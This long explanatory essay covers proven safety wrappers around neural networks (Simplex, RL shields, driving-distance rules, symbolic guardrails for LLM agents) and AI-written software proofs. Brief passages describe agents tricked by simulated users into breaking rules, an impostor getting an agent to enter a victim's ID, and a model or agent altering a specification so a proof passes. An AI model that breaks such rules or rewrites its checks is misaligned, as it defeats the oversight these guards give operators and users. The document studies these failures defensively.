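Other researchers work on proving that a company ran the model it claims to have run. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a customer check the computation without seeing the model's private weights. Checking a small 12-layer model took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds when 12 parts of the processor shared the work. This could expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but a genuine model that gives dangerous medical advice would still pass the check.

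Nobody has proved that a current chatbot will never give dangerous advice, and faster verification tools would not be enough, because nobody has a formula for "dangerous advice". The number of possible prompts, about 10^47 for just ten tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, doesn't by itself make a proof impossible, since bounds can cover large regions of prompts at once. A bank, however, can write down the rule that its AI agent must never move money without a customer's approval, and it can prove that the program that makes the transfers follows this rule, whatever the language model outputs.

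## What does a proven safety rule around a network cost?

The bank's transfer program and the insulin pump's dose limit use the same design. Engineers prove properties of a much simpler program that sits between the network and the outside world, and leave the network itself unproved. They call this runtime assurance when the simpler program monitors the network during operation and overrides it before it breaks a safety rule.

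Checking a finished Sudoku can take as long as necessary, but a drone keeps moving while a monitor checks its network's commands. If the monitor waits until the drone is about to hit a wall, the drone can't stop in time. The monitor has to step in while the drone still has a safe way out, so it will sometimes override a network that would have missed the wall anyway. Much of the rule's downside comes from these unnecessary interventions.

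### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers have used in avionics and robotics. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, divide it into three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well but has no safety proof. It may be a neural network.
- The safe controller is usually slower, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine within a set of safe states.
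- The decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and puts one of the two controllers in charge.

Suppose the decision module runs every Δ seconds. At each check, it computes every state the machine could reach in the next 2Δ seconds, whatever the advanced controller does. If all those states are safe, the advanced controller stays in charge; otherwise, the safe controller takes over. The calculation covers two intervals because the next check is Δ seconds away and the safe controller then needs time to act.

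The proof is an induction, like the one for the railway signals. If the machine passes a check, nothing the advanced controller does can make it unsafe before the safe controller can take over. Once the safe controller takes over, its own proof applies. As with the insulin pump, the proof holds for any network.

Desai and colleagues tested the design on a surveillance drone, which had to avoid running out of battery in the air. Let b be the remaining charge, c the most charge that any commands could use in 2Δ seconds, and L the charge needed to land. The drone must land when

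b − c < L

If c is 2% and L is 10% (invented figures), the drone lands once its charge falls below 12%. The researchers set L to the charge needed to land from the drone's maximum height, because they could calculate that in advance. A drone hovering just above the ground therefore lands sooner than it has to.

The performance penalty was larger for obstacle avoidance. The drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a short course with the advanced controller alone, which could hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with runtime assurance, or 40% longer, and 24 seconds with only the controller that had been proved safe, or 140% longer. With a longer interval between checks, the decision module has to switch to the safe controller farther from obstacles, which leaves that slower controller in charge of more of the airspace.

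In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,505 km in 104 hours of simulation. The advanced controllers flew it more than 96% of the time, and a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours, although the theorem implied it never would. In each case the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer hadn't run the safe controller in time. The proof assumed that every program would run on schedule, and the operating system didn't ensure that. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left that for later work.

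### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

Because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, a program's training can be dangerous as well as its use. A shield blocks unsafe actions during both. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The calculation treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game:

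1. Start with every state that obeys the rule.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the set if the surroundings made the worst possible move.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

From any remaining state, at least one action keeps the system inside the set, whatever happens in its surroundings. The shield blocks every action that could take the system out of the set.

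One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

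Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model. A better model can therefore let it block less. If engineers fitted a valve that let in at most 1 litre a second, opening it would add at most 3 litres, and the shield could allow it to open with up to 96 litres in the tank.

In another experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. It received a reward for each step in the right direction and a penalty for hitting a wall. Without a shield, its reward rose over time, but the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. With a shield, the car never crashed and the reward rose faster. A plausible reason is that each crash forced the car to restart, which used up training time.

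Shields don't always improve performance. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, a shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing but made no difference to the score. In a small grid world with a moving opponent, a robot found the best route when the shield let it rank three actions by preference and didn't penalise it for unsafe choices. With other settings, it settled on a worse route.

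All four test problems were simple simulations. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. A shield that replaces unsafe actions also has to stay on after training, because the program may never have learned to avoid those actions.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated driving from Mobileye, a company that sells driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that it is impossible to guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS instead aims to guarantee that the car never causes a crash, and its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

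In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up. The car behind responds after a delay and brakes less sharply. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so it is enough to compare stopping distances. The minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

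Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31 metres before it starts braking, and by then it is moving at 32 m/s. It then needs 32²/8 = 128 metres to stop, while the front car needs 30²/16 = 56 metres. The safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 85 metres and the safe distance to about 60 metres. The table also gives the number of cars that could use one lane in an hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

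| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with own braking of 4 m/s² | 103 m | 1,000 |
| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 79 m | 1,280 |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 60 m | 1,660 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 159 m | 660 |

How much road capacity the rule gives up therefore depends on its assumptions. For the same car at the same speed, the same theorem allows anything from 660 to 1,660 cars an hour. Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which at 30 m/s is 60 metres. A car that can count on braking at 6 m/s² needs no more room than that, but with the more cautious figure it needs a gap 70% longer, or 103 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds almost 5 metres to that longer gap. Such delays can arise when part of the driving software runs on a remote computer, an arrangement that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive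 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) studies.

An optimistic assumption about braking lets a car follow more closely, but can lead to a crash if it is wrong. Suppose a car follows at 60 metres because its engineers assumed braking of 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 18 m/s, or 66 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the braking values, because they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. They also suggest different values for wet or icy roads.

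Researchers have since checked part of the argument by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars driving in a line don't collide if they follow RSS. It also derives monitors from the formal model to check whether a simulated car behaves as the model assumes.

### Rules for software agents

A software agent, such as an airline's booking assistant, acts by calling other programs, for example one that cancels a ticket. A guard can check each call before it goes through. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails. They contrast these guardrails with training a model to behave well or using a second model to monitor it, methods that make violations rarer but can't rule them out.

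Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 sets of tests of agents' safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave it only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They then examined the requirements for three assistants, which handled airline bookings, in-car voice commands and medical records. Symbolic rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

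The share varied from 17 of 18 requirements for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical one. The medical figure is less reliable because language models wrote those requirements. The rules that code couldn't enforce included using a neutral tone, not inventing information, and not offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". Engineers could make the last rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer types "compensation", but that would frustrate a customer who asked for "some money back".

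Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without guardrails:

| Test and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the guardrails reject every call that would break one. The effect on task success is more informative, since many people expect guardrails to make agents less useful. Success rose in all four cases, but the airline improvements could easily be due to chance. With 50 airline tasks, the rise from 68% to 70% is a single task. The medical agent's 67% with guardrails is also not clearly better than the 64% it scored without them when it used a more general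 set of tools.

These guardrails seem to have done no noticeable harm to performance, and they probably helped in the car. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining which rule it broke, so it can try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly. Newer models may break fewer rules without guardrails, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. That would reduce their benefit in ordinary use, but a company that can't tolerate a single violation would still have a reason to keep them. When simulated users tried to trick the medical agent, it broke a rule in 62% of runs without guardrails.

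### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon sells a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which uses formal logic to compare a language model's answers with a set of rules, such as a company's policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The figure measures how well the tool judges answers, not how often the language model is correct, and "up to" makes it a best case.

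The figure also comes from the vendor, and it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error with very different consequences. A tool with 99% accuracy misjudges 100 answers in 10,000. Customers wait longer if those are correct answers that the tool rejects, but if they are wrong answers that it approves, customers act on bad advice that seems to have mathematical backing. An accuracy rate is a track record, like the hospital classifier's 99.9%, although AWS describes the result as "provable assurance". A sound solver makes no logical errors, so the remaining mistakes probably arise when the system turns ordinary sentences into formal statements.

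AWS's documentation adds that the checks work in "detect mode only". They report problems but don't block the answer, so the customer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. In Simplex terms, Amazon supplies part of the decision module, and the customer has to supply the fallback.

### When the guard has the wrong information

All these guards rely on a description of the situation, and that description can be wrong. Desai and colleagues assumed that the drone's estimates of its own position and speed were accurate within known limits. The RSS formula needs the distance and speed of the car in front. In the airline test, the agent itself fills in the customer's ID for the ownership check, so an impostor who persuades it to enter the ticket holder's ID could pass the check. Taking the ID directly from a secure login would prevent this.

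The errors can be subtler when a network supplies the description. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, and nobody notices because the car stops either way. If engineers then use the same network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians without its software detecting a broken rule.

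Engineers can allow for small sensor errors by adding a margin. If a sensor can overstate the gap by 3 metres and the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the car behind needs a gap of about 113 metres instead of 103. But a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' answer is redundant sensing, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. They aim for fewer than one death in a billion hours of driving and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would validate the sensing. If two subsystems fail independently, each about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, checking that a subsystem fails no more often than that takes about 95,000 hours of data without a failure.

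The weak point is the assumption that the subsystems fail independently, as it was when separate teams wrote versions of the same program. If just 1% of one subsystem's failures come from something that also disables the other, such as thick fog, both will fail together about once in 3 million hours. Redundancy also reduces performance, because a car that brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both.

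Another option is a shield that accounts for uncertainty. On a slippery floor beside a pit of lava, every route may carry some risk, so a shield that allowed only risk-free moves could leave a robot with none. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for probabilistic shields, which let engineers set a threshold for the probability of eventually reaching the lava. A higher threshold gives the robot more freedom but a weaker guarantee. Small risks also add up over many moves, so if each of 100 moves carries an independent 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63%.

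A probabilistic guard also depends on having the right probabilities. *ETA Coordination at UAM Corridor Merging Points* (2026) compares two ways of spacing aircraft that merge into a shared air corridor. Spacing based on the worst case was safer than spacing based on probabilities, but it let fewer aircraft through when disturbances were mild. The probabilistic spacing became less safe when the aircraft strayed far from the assumed pattern. A probabilistic guard is therefore a good choice where engineers have plenty of data on how the surroundings behave, unless the main danger is something unusual.

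### When the guard is nearly free

The loss from a guard depends mainly on how often it intervenes and how much is lost each time. Both are small for the airline agent, because most legitimate requests involve nothing close to a forbidden action, the check uses an exact record of who owns the ticket, and a blocked agent can try again. A company therefore needs a good reason not to have a guard like this.

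The drone is an intermediate case. It lost little time in open air but 40% on a tight course, because the fastest route ran close to the obstacles. Cars have a similar problem in heavy traffic. A car that leaves 103 metres in front of it encourages other drivers to move into the gap, and each time one does, the rule makes the car fall back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

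A safety rule severely limits a system when the useful actions lie inside the safety margin. Suppose a surgical robot must never cut within 5 millimetres of an artery, because the measured distance could be wrong by that much. If a tumour is 3 millimetres from the artery, the rule prevents the robot from removing it. The surgeon can accept a higher risk, use a more accurate sensor or operate without the robot, but a better network would not help.

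The lack of a safe fallback is just as serious. A car can usually slow down and a small drone can land, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air, and withholding insulin for too long is dangerous. In such cases the fallback has to keep doing the task, so engineers must prove that a much more capable controller is safe, and the guard becomes much less simple.

Engineers can estimate how much a safety rule would interfere before enforcing it. Hong and colleagues counted violations by running their guardrails in a mode that recorded forbidden calls without blocking them. A hospital or car maker could do the same in a simulator or under human supervision, then check how many of the recorded interventions would have prevented harm and how many would have interfered needlessly.

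## Has AI made proof cheap enough for ordinary software?

Engineers keep the proved part of a system small partly because proofs have taken so much work. seL4's correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, which few companies would spend on an ordinary program. Language models can now write proofs about software, and in late 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each announced very large ones. Proofs seem to have become much cheaper to produce, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models. People who understand the software still have to decide what to prove.

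### How a model and a checker write a proof together

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. Her specification has two requirements: the result must be at least as large as every number in the list, and it must itself be in the list. A language model writes a program and a proof. A proof checker such as Lean then accepts the proof or returns an error message showing what is still unproved. The work might go like this:

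1. The first program starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number. The checker accepts the proof of the first requirement but reports that nothing shows the result is in the list. This is a real bug, because the program returns 0 when the list is −5 and −2.
2. The second program starts with the first number in the list. The checker now objects that an empty list has no first number.
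3. No program can meet the specification for an empty list, because no result can be in it. The programmer therefore limits the specification to lists with at least one number. The model adjusts its proof and the checker accepts it.

Both requirements are necessary. With only the first, the model could write a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store.

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Each wrong guess takes time and money. If an attempt costs $2 and has a 5% chance of success, a proof takes 20 attempts and costs $40 on average. With a weaker model that succeeds 1% of the time, the average cost is $200, but the finished proof is just as valid. This assumes that the checker is sound, which the false Collatz proof showed is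 not always true. It also assumes that the model can't change the specification to make the proof easier.

Sometimes the model never finds a proof. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a DeepMind system solved nine of the 353 open problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars a problem. If all 353 attempts cost $300 each, the total comes to almost $12,000 per proof. The simplest version of the system, a language model that reads Lean's error messages and tries again, could also prove all nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

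### Benchmark scores

Vericoding means writing a program and a proof from a given specification. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 such specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Some of the gap may come from differences in the problems, but Dafny and Verus also pass much of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model usually has to supply more of the steps. Newer closed models from US companies scored about the same on part of the Lean set when run without extended reasoning.

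The CLEVER benchmark also tests whether models can write specifications. For each of its 161 problems, the model gets a description in English and has to write a formal specification, then prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. The model must then write a program and prove it correct. In the original tests in 2025, the best systems completed only one problem. Claude Code has since achieved high success rates both in writing the specifications and on the whole task, according to ScienceToStartup. Claude Code is an agent, so it can run Lean and respond to the errors.

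Companies also publish scores for their own provers. In *Aleph Prover*, Logical Intelligence reports that its system scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software, compared with 69% for a competitor's system and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro.

High scores on CLEVER are weaker evidence about ordinary programming than they appear. Its problems come from a well-known set of short Python exercises, which the models have probably seen in training. CLEVER also compares the model's specification with a hidden one, which a programmer starting a new project doesn't have.

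### 123 libraries that should not crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) claims that verification is no longer impractical for most real-world projects.

The researchers avoided writing a new specification for each library. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs to find crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications, according to the news site RBC-Ukraine.

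EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for each of the 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits.

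The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Each program has a single thread and contains all its library code. Proving theorems about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler and brings supporting code into the proof. A similar proof about lean-zip should have failed at the faulty function in Lean's runtime, which the proofs about lean-zip's source code did not cover.

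Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). RBC-Ukraine puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

Writing 180 million lines once would cost roughly $54,000, or about $225 per entry point, assuming 12 tokens per line and $25 per million tokens. Failed attempts could raise the cost many times over, while ordinary programs that generate repetitive parts of a proof could lower it. Even $2,250 per entry point, ten times the estimate, would be far less than an expert's salary for the months or years that such proofs used to take.

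The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years, hundreds of them according to RBC-Ukraine. Triggering one bug, in an image decoder, took an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such large inputs because each one takes so long to run. Another bug let a counter fall below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the new versions.

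"Does not crash" is a useful requirement, because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it is a weak one. An image decoder would satisfy it even if it turned every photograph upside down, or if a careless repair made it reject every file. The libraries therefore still need ordinary tests to show that they produce the right output.

The 123 libraries may also be easier than average, since OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,000 projects and the study excluded programs with several threads. The theorem covers only the RISC-V version, and most phones and servers don't use RISC-V processors. Correcting a bug in the source code still helps users of every processor.

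### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a property much harder to state, the security of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced on 10 November that AI agents had verified the protocol's core protections "down to machine instructions". They call the system AlphaProof Code.

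The protocol keeps changing its encryption keys, so a thief who copies the secrets from a phone should not be able to read earlier messages. Later messages should also be safe once the thief has lost access and the two phones have exchanged fresh keys. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises of this kind.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models worked together on the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Gemini agents then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million about the compiled program. Libnanews reports that all of this depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions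 that people have to trust. Lean therefore checks about 250 lines for every line that people need to read.

DeepMind also tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is a good way to catch a specification that is too weak, since it might have let the bugs through. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind.

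EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorem covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, built from part of Signal's library. It does not cover the whole library or WhatsApp's version. Some press accounts make the result sound broader. ETV Bharat's headline, for example, says that AlphaProof Code proved that Signal's and WhatsApp's encryption works.

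| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs cover | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One small program for one-to-one messaging |
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Confidentiality, authentication and protection after some compromises |
| Main assumptions | The model of RISC-V and Linux is accurate, and inputs are under 64 MB | The model of Arm and Linux is accurate, and the low-level cryptography works |
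| Length of the proofs | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| New bugs found | Hundreds | None |

DeepMind says that the project took four weeks and that such work used to take expert teams years. It also claims to be the first to verify the implementation of a widely used protocol of this kind by any method. Four weeks is hard to compare with seL4's person-years without knowing how many experts took part and how much computing they used. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google has not disclosed the cost and that Signal's own earlier verification work made the project faster.

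Anyone can rerun the checker on the specifications and proofs that DeepMind is publishing. That would confirm the theorems, but someone would still have to examine the trusted lines. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, an outside critique of both projects, Keles (2026) argues that their trusted parts are still huge because they include descriptions of the processor and how Linux runs a program. He also objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and wants people to name the property and the program instead. Older verified systems earned trust partly through years of peer review and use by other researchers, and he doubts that such scrutiny can keep up with the number of proofs AI now produces.

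### Specifications that say the wrong thing

DeepMind researchers quoted by Tom's Hardware say that most of their effort went into specifications and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Models can also help write specifications, but if they get one wrong, a proof checker won't catch the mistake.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests how models translate mathematical steps into Lean. One step was deliberately wrong: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. A model translated the step but added the condition that x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number makes 3^x equal 5, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the false step became a provable theorem.

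Such errors seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time, so almost a third of the translations that compiled did not match the meaning of the originals. In another study, models judging specifications written by other models missed a quarter of the faults.

An AI model can also prove theorems about the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a data store, keeps copies of its records consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the model from a published paper about the general method. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic and DeepMind largely avoided this problem by proving theorems about the compiled programs themselves.

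Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress how much experts are still needed. But they also welcome AI-written formal models for finding bugs. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked an AI model to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Those corrections are useful even if the formal model is incomplete, because programmers can check each bug in the real code.

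### Twenty-one known bugs

If formalising code is mainly useful for finding bugs, informal reasoning might find them more cheaply. In December 2026 Anthropic compared four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its own rules but may not crash, so a proof that the program never crashes would miss many of them.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the experiment. The researchers chose 21 bugs in a database, an image library and two compression programs, all disclosed between 2016 and 2026. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each bug was fixed. To score, the model had to supply an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the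 code broke.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which the model studies the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof, in which the model argues in ordinary language that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, in which a solver looks for inputs that lead to a violation | 0 | 13 from reading the code, of which the solver confirmed 2 |
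| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance. Supplying the rule had a much clearer effect, raising the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21. The model could usually find the fault once it knew what the code was meant to do, and its main difficulty was working that out from the code alone. This supports DeepMind's view that specifications are now what is in short supply.

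But the experiment probably exaggerates how much a complete specification would help. The researchers already knew which rule each bug broke and supplied only that rule. A full specification of a database would contain many rules, nearly all of which the code obeys. The model would have to check every one to find the violation, which would take longer and give it more chances to overlook something.

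The models may also have remembered some bugs from their training data. When the researchers named the bugs without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. The 15 bugs that Claude Mythos 5.2 found by code review without the rules included 10 of the 12 that at least one model recalled, but only 5 of the 9 that none did. Claude Opus 4.5 had found only one of those nine, so memory doesn't explain all the improvement.

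### Is informal reasoning good enough?

None of the four methods in Anthropic's experiment produced a machine-checked proof, so the results don't show whether formal or informal proofs find more bugs. Category Labs reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that formally verifying parts of its Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. This is one team's account of its own code, and newer models might have found the bugs.

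Informal reasoning needs no mathematical description of a processor or a programming language, so a team can use it on almost any code. Anthropic's researchers used informal proofs to find more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether programs are safe to run inside the kernel. A bug in the verifier could let a dangerous program through.

A bug report that includes an input triggering the bug is also a kind of certificate, because a programmer can run the input to check it. People have to spend more time checking reports that lack such an input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* says that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. In a larger review, outside firms confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 reports, or 91%,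 but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) says that those 1,900 were probably not a random sample.

Informal arguments are least reliable when used to show that no bug exists. With the rule supplied, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, that result is compatible with missing up to 13% of similar bugs. A machine-checked proof rules out all bugs that violate the property it covers.

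Most companies can therefore sensibly start with code review and informal proofs. These methods remove many bugs quickly, and the experiment suggests that they work much better if someone writes down the important rules first. Those rules can later become formal specifications. Full proof is worth the extra effort for code that attackers will study with the same models, such as encryption or programs that open files from strangers, because one missed bug there could be enough for an attack to succeed.

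### Who writes the specification, and who reads it?

Sometimes a specification already exists in another form, such as the fuzz tests that Anthropic and Theorem used. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft turns published cryptographic standards into formal specifications for its own library. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, the specification for a translated program comes from the original program, because the two must behave the same way. This saves a great deal of writing, but a faithful translation also preserves the original's bugs.

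Many business programs have no such standard or reliable older version. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must then define how the application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it. In a hospital, the person who knows when a second nurse must approve a drug is probably a pharmacist who can't read Lean. A model could translate the formal rule back into English for her, but the same mistake might be hidden in both versions. It would be safer to show her concrete cases, such as a patient who receives the same drug from two wards, and ask what should happen. If her answer differs from the specification, the specification needs to change.

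At 100 lines an hour, even a specialist would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines. Many of those lines describe the processor and Linux, so other projects could reuse them and share the work of checking them. Each new program still needs its own security goals, and someone who knows how people will use the program has to judge those goals.

### Keeping a proof up to date

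Ordinary software changes often, and any change can break a proof. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, whose team changed a constant in a Lean theorem from 12 to 11 and found that about 90% of the proof's thousands of lines still worked. If 10% of a 600,000-line proof failed after a software update, 60,000 lines would need repair, which no volunteer would do by hand. But Claude produced new proofs for the libraries it had corrected, which suggests that models can take over much of this work.

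Proofs about compiled programs may need repair more often than proofs about source code, because a new version of the compiler can rearrange thousands of instructions even when the source code hasn't changed. The old proof remains valid for the old compiled program, but users need security updates quickly. If the model can't repair the proof in time, the developers have to choose between releasing unproved code and leaving a known vulnerability unpatched.

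The specification also has to change when people want the software to behave differently. If an agent may edit the specification whenever a proof fails, it can remove any requirement the new code violates, and the checker will accept the result. Every change to the specification should therefore need approval from someone who understands the requirement, even if nobody reads the proof.

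## What certifiers and courts require someone to show

A company that uses a neural network may have to justify the system to a certifier before it goes into service, and to a court after it has harmed someone. Some researchers want the company to show steps that people can follow from the facts to the decision, while others think a good track record is enough.

### Three rules against 130 questions

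In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An interpretable model has a form that lets people see how it reaches each answer.

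Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that would do the same job. It minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

so if λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years if any of these holds:

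- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of both kinds of error. The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

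COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Two of her other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model predicted just as well. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, performance varied by at most 1% between methods.

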